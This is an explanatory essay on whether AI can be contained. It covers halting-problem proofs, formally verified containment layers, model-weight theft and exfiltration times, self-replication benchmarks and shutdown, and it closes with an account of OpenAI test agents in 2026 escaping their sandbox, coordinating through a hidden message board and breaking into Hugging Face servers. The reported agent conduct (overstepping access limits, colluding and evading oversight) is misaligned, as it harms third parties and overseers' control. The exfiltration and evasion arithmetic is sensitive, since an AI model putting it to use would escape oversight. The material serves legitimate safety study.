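A more intelligent checker wouldn't help. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues that, under known physics, no machine can compute anything a Turing machine couldn't compute with enough time and tape. A superintelligence might be much faster, but it couldn't solve the halting problem either.

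### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and his co-authors posted a first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* in 2016, five years before a journal published it. They treat an AI as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Their ideal guard has two parts. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run if Harm returns "false".

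They generously assume that somebody has defined harm precisely. They also assume that the AI's programming language includes an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms people and takes a finite time. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* then proves that Harm can't exist:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is right about every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T finishes on I.
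3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans().
4. Running T can't hurt anybody, since it is only a calculation on an isolated machine. So HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and never gets as far as harming anyone if T runs for ever.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. It returns "true" exactly when T finishes on I.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such procedure as Harm.

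To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that a Turing machine can, and that it could receive any input from the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. In the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan explains that while the checking program hasn't answered, nobody can tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has already stopped the harmful AI.

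*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already applied the halting problem to machines that are supposed to behave ethically. The general result behind both papers is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program correctly identifies prime numbers.

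Alfonseca and his co-authors use Rice's theorem to argue that we might not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. But they state the theorem too broadly, applying it to every non-trivial property. Having five states is a non-trivial property, and anyone can check it by counting. Fox points out that Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, so two programs that always give the same output for the same input must either both have the property or both lack it. Whether a machine is superintelligent probably also depends on how fast it works, since few people would call a chatbot superintelligent if it took a year to answer each question.

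Fox thinks the same is true of containment. Two programs can always give the same answers even though one of them writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering. Anyone who can read the memory learns the secret from that program, so on Fox's definition only the other one is contained. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

This objection weakens the claim about recognising a superintelligence more than it does the main proof. Fox accepts that the problem is undecidable if "contained" just means that the machine's outputs never harm people, which is how Alfonseca and his co-authors use the word. Fox also suspects that containment in the stricter sense is undecidable, partly because Yudkowsky and Corwin persuaded gatekeepers to release them. This seems a weak reason, because those games tested whether people give in to arguments, not what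 an algorithm can decide.

### What the uncontainability proof leaves open

The 2021 paper defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The proof concerns this standard, although the paper's title suggests that every barrier will fail. A parole board that met the same standard would release every harmless prisoner and keep every dangerous one. Prisons can hold people even though no parole board achieves this.

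The proof would also apply to prisoners. Alfonseca and his co-authors quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, meaning that he can carry out any program by hand. If a prisoner resolved to work through a calculation and attack a guard when he finished it, no general procedure could predict whether he would ever attack. The warden could still keep him locked in without that prediction, so the proof gives no reason to think an AI is harder to contain than a person.

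People can also prove things about particular programs. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Their example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which is perfectly predictable. They compare this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI*, which is very pessimistic about containment, says that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

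The 2021 paper mentions about forty Turing machines with five states that people believed would run forever, though nobody had proved it. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished proving it in 2024, using separate arguments for the most difficult machines. These proofs did not require a general solution to the halting problem, which is still undecidable.

Alfonseca and his co-authors would answer that a superintelligence could run any other program, so it isn't one fixed, simple program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that such an AI could still solve the problems people care about. This is true in principle, but developers have mostly built agents that write and run their own code, because those agents are more useful.

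Guards can also block any program that a checker can't prove harmless within a set time, such as an hour. The time limit deals with Rahwan's worry about a checker that never finishes. The Linux kernel already does something similar with small programs that users ask to run inside it. It accepts a program only if its checker can show that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, so it rejects some harmless programs too.

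The 2021 paper allows for approximate solutions, but says that even in the best case they leave a small, positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A checker can err by letting a harmful program through or by blocking a harmless one. Any checker will fail on infinitely many programs, because if it failed on only finitely many, somebody could add a list of the right answers, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* explains for the halting problem. But the undecidability proof doesn't require the checker to let any harmful program through. A checker that blocks everything never does, and a useful one would allow some harmless programs while blocking others unnecessarily.

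Isolation doesn't require a prediction, because a computer in a sealed room with no output can't act on anyone, whatever program it runs. The proof depends on this, since step 4 assumes that an isolated machine can run any T without harming anybody. If isolation never worked, HaltHarm might do harm before T had finished, and the argument would fail.

### Finite computers

Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M states. If it runs for longer than 2^M steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle for ever. A checker could therefore simulate the computer for 2^M steps and see whether it stops.

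This helps very little in practice. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives 2^80 as an example of a manageable number of steps. A computer that checked a billion billion steps per second would need two weeks for that. It would need 40,000 years to check every possible state of a machine with 100 bits of memory, which hold about twelve letters of text. For a machine with one megabit of memory, less than a typical phone photo takes up, the number of possible states has over 300,000 digits. The checking computer must also be bigger than the one it checks, and checking the checker would take an even bigger one.

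The same researchers show that part of the problem is easier for language models. A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each fragment of text, so that calculation always finishes. An agent runs the model in a loop that might never end, but a limit on the number of steps guarantees that it stops. With that limit, it is possible in principle to determine whether the agent will cause harm, though not quickly. The limit doesn't make the agent safe, since an agent can delete a database on its first step.

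It is possible to prove something about every case without checking each one. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding every pair. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems from parts with known properties, so that people can prove what the whole system will do. One such part is a filter that passes each of the model's outputs to a judging function and replaces any output that fails with a safe one.

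Their simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The network might return 1.3, which is not a valid probability. If a final step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the result always lies between 0 and 1. The proof takes one line and requires no knowledge of how the network works. The network may still mistake a dog for a cat.

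### The AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney apply the same idea to agents in a method they call containment verification. Their proof is about the containment layer, not the model. This layer is the program that receives the model's chosen action and decides what to do in the outside world.

They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language in which people state what a piece of code must do and an automatic verifier checks that it always does it. In the Dafny code, the AI is a procedure with no contents. The code specifies only that the procedure returns a value of the type Action, so the proof has to work for every possible value. Computer scientists call this "havoc". The proof is the same whether the actions come from a helpful assistant, a hostile superintelligence or a random number generator.

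Moon and Varshney call their guarantee universal because it covers every action the interface can express, whereas a test covers only the situations somebody tried.

To state the theorem, let *s* be the state of the layer before a step, *a* the action the AI chooses, *e* the effect the layer lets out and *s*′ the state afterwards. If the layer refuses an action, *e* is "no effect". A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true if the step is permitted and false otherwise.

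The proof uses two descriptions of the layer. M is a simple specification, and I is a detailed model of how the software works. Each has its own version of the policy, written Π_M and Π_I. Both must define at least one possible next step for every state and action. The theorem has two further conditions, which Moon and Varshney label A1 and A2:

- A1: whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses, every step of M satisfies Π_M.
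- A2: I refines M, which means three things. They start in matching states (R1). From matching states, every step that I can take in response to an action has a counterpart in M, with the same action, a corresponding effect and matching states afterwards (R2). If the step in M satisfies Π_M, then the matching step in I satisfies Π_I (R3).

If these conditions hold, then for every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every step *i*,

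Π_I(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is true.

The proof goes one step at a time, starting with the two descriptions in matching states. Whenever I takes a step, R2 provides a matching step in M, so the states still match afterward. A1 guarantees that the step in M is permitted, and R3 then implies that the step in I is permitted too. The proof doesn't depend on why the AI chooses an action, so it holds for any AI.

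### One permitted folder

Suppose an agent writes reports, and its operators want it to write files only in the folder /work/. (This example adapts a rule for reading files that Moon and Varshney verified.) The agent has two kinds of action: Write(*p*, *t*), which puts text *t* in a file at path *p*, and Stop. The layer keeps a list, W, of the files the agent has written. The policy is that every file in W is inside /work/.

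When the layer receives Write(*p*, *t*), it checks whether *p* is inside /work/. If so, it writes the file and adds *p* to W. Otherwise it does nothing.

| Situation | What the layer does | Why the policy still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The start | Nothing yet | W is empty, so no file in it is outside /work/ |
| Write, with *p* inside /work/ | Writes the file and adds *p* to W | The earlier files were inside, and so is the new one |
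| Write, with *p* outside /work/ | Nothing | W hasn't changed |
| Stop | Ends the run | W hasn't changed |

The agent could choose from an enormous number of paths, but each one is either inside the folder or outside it, so there are no other cases. If the policy holds before a step, it holds afterwards, so it holds after any number of steps. The table establishes A1 for this small specification. To establish A2, someone would have to show that the actual code, including how it stores lists and compares paths, never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

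The reasoning does not depend on the text *t*, so the policy holds even if the agent writes a convincing lie in /work/report.txt and somebody acts on it.

The statement that Moon and Varshney proved about reading files compares only the beginning of a path with the name of the permitted folder. A path can pass this comparison and still lead outside the folder, because operating systems let a path go back up to a parent folder and let a file in one folder link to a file in another. Some other part of the system therefore has to deal with such paths first. *L3M* (2026), which describes a later verified runtime for agents, includes separate theorems about parent folders and links. It also warns that each theorem is about a check, and applies to a real run only in combination with trusted parts that the theorems don't cover.

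### Effect exclusivity and the trusted base

The theorem covers the effects in the model. To apply it to a running system, operators must also assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the layer's interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. If it holds, every outside effect obeys the policy.

In the example, effect exclusivity means that Write is the agent's only way to change a file. If an engineer later adds a tool that saves pictures directly to the disk, the agent can save a picture anywhere the tool can reach. The proof is still valid and Dafny will still accept it, because the new tool isn't in the model.

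Moon and Varshney list what people have to trust once Dafny has accepted the proof:

- the policy, since the proof doesn't show that it is the right one;
- the definitions that match states and events in the detailed model to those in the specification;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action, and the small program that passes the action to the layer;
- Dafny's verifier, and the compiler that turns the verified code into Python.

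They don't have to trust the AI, its training or its prompts, which is an achievement. But the list omits part of the trusted base, because effect exclusivity depends on the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware. If a kernel flaw lets the agent's code write directly to the disk, some effects no longer pass through the interface. The model leaves out timing and side channels, so a program could signal in the way Lampson described without breaking any rule. It also leaves out chip faults and unplanned physical effects like those Thompson's circuit used.

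Moon and Varshney say that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem but only partly true of a real system. A more capable model can't find an action that breaks the proof, because there isn't one, but it may well be better at finding a bug in the kernel or a tool that somebody connected without going through the layer. Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox underneath for this reason.

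Engineers may be able to bring more of the trusted base within the proof. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein published a proof that the code of a small operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification, assuming the hardware works. But somebody still has to decide what policy to specify, because a proof can only show that the software follows its specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, but a specification enters the trusted base only after a person has reviewed it. The agents can't then change it to make their work easier, within limits the researchers measured. The paper accepts that nobody can prove the specification correct.

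*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a proof checker can establish and what people must assume about the deployed system. Its proof checker, Lean, confirms that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but the paper separately assumes that the monitor in the operating system catches every relevant event. Reporting the proof this way seems very sensible, because an operator should look for trouble in the assumptions.

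### What Moon and Varshney verified

They tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines for building agents. PocketFlow represents an agent as a diagram of steps joined by labelled arrows. After each step, it follows the arrow whose label matches the chosen action. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only in its workspace, use only the tools on a list, and take no more than a set number of steps.

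Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny rejects incorrect proofs, so the specifications are the greater concern. Because a model that has seen the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, Moon and Varshney showed the model only the interface before it wrote the safety property. They also required that the specification be valid Dafny, and that verification fail both when they removed most of the proof's content and when they put a plausible mistake into it.

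They ran the process four times on two small agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof and took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the diagram. They compiled the verified code into Python and gave it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. The compiled code recorded only permitted events. They believe this is the first deductive verification of a framework for agents.

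The document agent's sensitive action was to add a document to the list of those it had read, and it was supposed to add only approved documents. Moon and Varshney's standard template had places for file paths and tool calls but none for documents. When the model could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the place for tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true simply because there were no tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof and all three quality checks passed, but the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read.

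When the model couldn't see the code, it treated each document as a tool call, and the rule then worked as intended. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each rule applies to something that can happen. An operator who had read only the word "verified" could not have known that this check was missing.

PocketFlow is a long way from a production system. Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work, and say the real engineering test is whether the method can cope with dozens of kinds of action and more complicated rules for handling them. A production system may also run many tasks at once, which their model doesn't cover. But the proof grows with the interface, not with the AI, so a company could swap in a much larger model without redoing the proof.

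*Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that checks an agent's actions against richer policies as the agent runs. Users write their own policy, for example to keep secret data out of the text that the agent receives, and a language model tries to prove in Lean that the policy's guarantees hold over any number of actions. The paper states a theorem covering seven such guarantees for the policy used in its experiments.

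### Why both proofs can be right

Alfonseca and his co-authors consider a single checker that can judge every program. Moon and Varshney examine one program, the containment layer, and prove that it handles every action correctly. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program, and such proofs are easier when the program is written with them in mind.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes verification, which determines whether a plan meets a specification, from enforcement, which includes blocking unsafe actions just before they happen. The 2021 proof shows that verification can't always succeed if the plan is an arbitrary program and the specification is "harms nobody". Moon and Varshney verify the enforcer once, and it then blocks forbidden actions without anyone having to predict them.

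Running HaltHarm behind the layer that guards /work/ shows the difference. HaltHarm starts running T, and nobody knows whether T will ever finish. If T never finishes, HaltHarm calculates until somebody turns it off. If T does finish, HaltHarm tries to run HarmHumans(), which in this example would wipe a hospital's disks. The layer accepts only Write and Stop, so HaltHarm can't wipe them. The layer protects the hospital without the operators ever having to find out whether HaltHarm is harmful.

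They gave up accuracy to achieve this. The layer blocks a harmless file if its path is outside /work/ and permits a harmful one if its path is inside. It therefore doesn't contain the AI by the 2021 definition, which requires stopping all harmful actions and no others. Someone can accept that a superintelligence is uncontainable in that sense and still have good reason to run an AI behind a verified layer.

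The halting problem matters again if the interface is too broad. Suppose the operators add an action called Run(*program*), which lets the agent run any program it has written, and a rule that the program must be harmless. To enforce that rule perfectly, the layer would need the Harm procedure, which doesn't exist. Moon and Varshney warn that with a general command like this, their guarantee only limits the agent to whatever the command allows.

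The operators could leave Run out, or they could run each program in a sandbox where all its effects pass through the same layer. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, anything a confined program calls must be trusted or confined. A coding agent that can't run code isn't much use, so its operators will usually confine the programs. The guarantee then depends mainly on the sandbox and the kernel, which Moon and Varshney's proof doesn't cover.

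## Copied weights and the off switch

If a sandbox or kernel fails badly enough, a model's weights may be copied to an outside computer. Copying leaves the original file intact, so the operators can't discover it the way guards discover an escape, by finding a prisoner missing at the next head count. They have to catch the copying as it happens, or find out later from something the copy does.

A stolen model is also harder to recapture than an escaped prisoner, who can only be in one place. Operators who find and delete a stolen copy can't tell whether the thief made others first. Switching off the original doesn't affect the stolen copy, and it takes the model away from its legitimate users.

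Unlike a warden whose prisoner has escaped, the operators still have an exact duplicate of the escaped model. They can test which requests the duplicate refuses and which tricks work on it, and expect the escaped copy to behave much the same until somebody retrains it.

### How long a copy takes to leave

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Sending one terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days.

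| What leaves | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key (512 bits) | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | Half a millisecond |
| A page of text (18,000 bits) | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond | 18 milliseconds |
| A small model (14 gigabytes) | 11 seconds | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| A large model (1 terabyte) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |

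A limit on outgoing traffic, like a limit on a covert channel, therefore protects a large file far better than it protects a short message. It works the same way no matter who sends the file, including the model itself.

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had introduced limits of this kind, which its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes as preliminary. Its security systems monitor for unusual amounts of outgoing data and can block the traffic. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into most of its other systems would find it very hard to finish before somebody noticed. The delay helps only if somebody is watching, since an unnoticed thief can wait 93 days.

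Operators can't make the limit as low as they like, because a useful model has to send answers to its users. A service that sends text to 10,000 people at once, at 50 fragments per second each and about four letters per fragment, needs around 16 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy a terabyte in six days, but one who had to hide the copying in 1% of it would need about 19 months. Compressing the file first would shorten these times in proportion.

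A traffic limit also doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so a dishonest employee shouldn't be able to do this alone. RAND (2024) points out that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. They can use an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, while the weights stay on machines that few people can reach.

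Some valuable information is much smaller than the weights. RAND notes that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, and leave the building with it. RAND concludes in a later report that techniques and design know-how are far harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. A rival who learned them would still have to pay to train a model.

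### The machines a copy needs

Stolen model weights can't do anything until someone loads them onto suitable machines, whereas an escaped prisoner takes his body with him. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. Holding it requires at least 14 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, since 13 would hold only 1,040. The model also needs memory for the conversations it is having.

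Some designs use only part of the model at each step. Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them at a time. This saves a lot of arithmetic but much less memory, because the next fragment of text may need a different part.

Very few people own 14 accelerators, which for now limits who can run a stolen copy of the largest models. Far fewer could train such a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights would need only enough computing to run them and the architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words.

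A thief can also rent accelerators, which costs less than buying them. The rental company then has a record of payment and can shut down the copy by turning off the machines, but it may not know what it is hosting.

Models also need less hardware when engineers store each number less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the example fits on seven accelerators instead of 14. Newer chips also have more memory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives its size as about 610 gigabytes and adds that a firm called Unsloth has compressed the model further, to between 233 and 378 gigabytes. These smaller versions would fit in the memory of the largest desktop Mac, although nobody has published measurements of how much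 quality the model loses.

Many models are small to begin with. Mistral has also released models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the largest of these takes up 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Scarce hardware offers no protection here, though a model this small is much less capable. Laptop-sized models keep getting more capable, so any protection that scarce hardware gives at a particular level of ability is likely to be temporary.

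### RAND's five levels and what laboratories claim

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights. The report ranks defences by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

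- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who are looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops the routine operations of leading state agencies.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop those agencies even when the theft is a top priority for them.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in early 2024. People, not the models themselves, leaked the files.

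No public source shows how well laboratories now protect their weights, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker says some weights are still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, but expects companies to move them into data centres.

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its own ASL-3 security standard, with more than 100 separate controls. The standard is meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is closest to RAND's level 3. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the standard covers organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted methods, and it excludes insiders who are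 sophisticated or recruited by a state.

The post argues that Anthropic probably falls short even of this. Outsiders can't tell whether that is right, because publishing a company's defences in enough detail to prove its claim would also help thieves. A reasonable compromise would be an independent auditor who is allowed to see the details but not publish them.

RAND's top security level is still largely a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is only the first revision of a standard for data centres that could meet it. RAND also assumed that commercial models have to be available online nearly all the time, which makes them difficult to isolate and much harder to protect than a model nobody needs to use.

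### Tests of whether a model could copy itself

To copy itself without human help, a model would have to send out the file containing its weights, find money to rent machines or steal access to them, install itself there, and keep the copy running after the owners noticed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these skills with a set of tasks called RepliBench.

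Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI ran the tests in controlled environments, and for RepliBench it simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, where it could. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were most successful at obtaining computing and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

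A 60% success rate on separate tasks doesn't mean that a model could replicate 60% of the time. If replication took five steps in a row, and each independently worked 60% of the time, all five would work only about 8% of the time. An agent that could retry failed steps would do better, and one that nearly always failed at the last step would do worse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

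RepliBench gives stronger evidence when models fail it than when they pass. AISI explains that a model which can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model which can do them all still might not manage the whole process. A score of 5% was therefore quite reassuring, while a score of 60% is less so, even though it doesn't show that a model can replicate by itself. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so its judgement about real conditions may already be out of date.

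AISI also reported no evidence so far of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The tests instruct the model to replicate, so they measure whether it can and provide little evidence about whether it would try without being told to.

### Large 4, or giving the boundary up by choice

Some companies publish their weights rather than try to contain them. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on its own service on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that anyone has been able to download them from Hugging Face since 29 October. The 610-gigabyte version takes about 80 minutes to download on a home connection of one gigabit per second.

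Mistral could remove the file, but it couldn't remove the copies people have already made. RAND excludes published models from its advice because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can get another. Mistral's licence lets people run the model, change it and build products with it, but they need a separate agreement to sell access to it as a service. Mistral can sue a company that breaks these terms, but the licence won't stop a criminal who runs the model in private.

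Not all of the safeguards transfer with the file either. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. But *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports Mistral's warning that the protections running on its servers don't automatically transfer to people who host the model themselves. Refusals learned in training do transfer, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

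There are still serious reasons to publish weights. According to the same Russian article, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026. A European company that rents an American model can have it switched off from another country, but one that has downloaded Large 4 can keep running it whatever either government decides. Defenders can use the model too, and some of Mistral's customers already use it to look for weaknesses in their own software.

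According to news.at, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, and it still limits access to a specialised variant to selected partners. RAND advises deciding for each model whether its risks justify controlling access. That seems right, but a company has to decide before release, when it knows least about what people will do with the model, and it can't undo the release afterwards.

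Open models also limit how much a laboratory gains by guarding its own weights. AISI cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that is still roughly true, a laboratory that perfectly protects its best model keeps the model's abilities out of general circulation for less than a year. The delay is useful if people use it to repair vulnerable software.

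### "We can just unplug it"

People often respond to worries about AI by saying that someone can always turn it off. British foreign-policy officials put this to the author of *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The author's answer uses the word "un-unpluggability" for whatever makes a system hard to shut down, and gives six sources of it:

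- Rapidity: the system gains power or does damage faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people don't notice its power or the harm it is doing until too late.
- Robustness: it has no single part whose failure would stop it.
- Dependence: other valuable things would stop with it.
- Defence: it can resist or deter a shutdown, for example with cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection.
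- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows.

None of these requires the system to want to survive. A company that switched off its payroll program on the last day of the month, for example, would soon switch it on again to pay its staff. The author sets aside whether an AI would have a motive to resist, and admits that the list is incomplete.

Several parties can usually stop a model that runs on its developer's service. The developer can stop the software, the owner of the data centre can cut the power, and a government can order either to act. Having several parties is a strength because any one of them is enough, but each can also wait for another to act. If a copy is stolen, the thief controls its off switch, and if the weights are open, each user can switch off only their own copy. The post asks who the "we" in "we can unplug it" is, and for a widely copied model there may be no group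 that can switch off every copy.

If a shutdown is slow, a model's weights can be copied elsewhere before it finishes. OpenAI's service may take 35 seconds to stop a research job. In that time, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry about 44 gigabytes, which is 4% of a one-terabyte file but three complete copies of a 14-gigabyte model. Operators may also take days to notice the problem before they start the shutdown.

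Defenders don't have to find every copy at once, but they do have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. If ten unauthorised copies each make one more every week, and defenders shut down 60% of all the copies at the end of each week, the total shrinks by a fifth each week. After about 11 weeks, there is on average less than one left. If defenders find only 40%, the total grows by a fifth each week, and after half a year there are more than a thousand. The weaknesses that AISI found at the later stages of replication matter here because a copy that can't keep its access to a machine has little time to make others.

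Engineers also make ordinary services hard to interrupt by spreading them over several sites, so that a power cut at one doesn't stop the rest. The post lists this as one way systems become harder to unplug. It is less of a problem while the company still has control, since software that can start instances at five sites can usually stop them at all five. It becomes a serious problem if that software fails or an attacker takes it over.

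The post predicts that dependence will cause trouble soonest, and emotional dependence perhaps as much as economic. There is some evidence for this. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% did so every day. When the companion app CharacterAI went down, negative posts rose sharply in an online community of its users, some of whom described withdrawal symptoms. A hospital that relied on a model to schedule operations would have better reasons than these users to object to a shutdown.

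Even so, the off switch is more useful than people who worry about AI sometimes assume. It works even on a system that nobody understands, because operators can cut the power without first predicting whether a program will do harm. No general procedure can make that prediction. The machines that run the largest models are also few, expensive and easy to find, and they use a lot of electricity. A thief who wanted to run a thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model would need thousands of accelerators, and somebody would notice the cost.

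Turning off a model is also reversible. The weights are still on the disk, so operators who stop it on a mere suspicion can start it again that afternoon if they were wrong. Courts rightly demand strong evidence before they lock a person up, but operators can switch off a model early and often, as long as the things that depend on it can manage without it for a while. A company could check this by turning its model off for an hour every month, at a time it chose, and seeing which customers had nothing to fall back on.

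## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

On 27 June 2026, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to AI agents that were probing the company's research network during a test. The people on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026), both published that August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

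### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the usual system prompts, the automatic review of agents' actions, or the filters that block hacking in its products.

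The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, though customers get it with the safeguards on, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of what followed.

With the other safeguards off, containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended most agents to have no contact with one another. The network controls were meant to block unauthorised outside connections and let staff trace agents' network activity. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them connect to an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet.

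Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some were impossible because the weakness in the target program couldn't be used in the way the task required. OpenAI had given very persistent agents some impossible tasks and only one useful connection out of the test environment.

### From a note in May to the break-in

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and left their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the same service, and around that time an OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden access. A month later agents gained administrator rights over the service. On 4 July they overloaded it, and it stopped working.

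OpenAI took the service offline the next day, then repaired it and tightened its permissions. This also unintentionally erased the notes. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

Erasing the old board couldn't undo what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the notes and internet access were available, and says this training reinforced the habit of probing the surrounding systems. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Each of these agents started fresh, but the board still held what earlier agents had found, and the model's weights retained some of what had worked.

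On 11 July, the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator rights over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data into public view. Fortune (2026) reports that they also got into four other services. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced three days later that somebody had attacked it.

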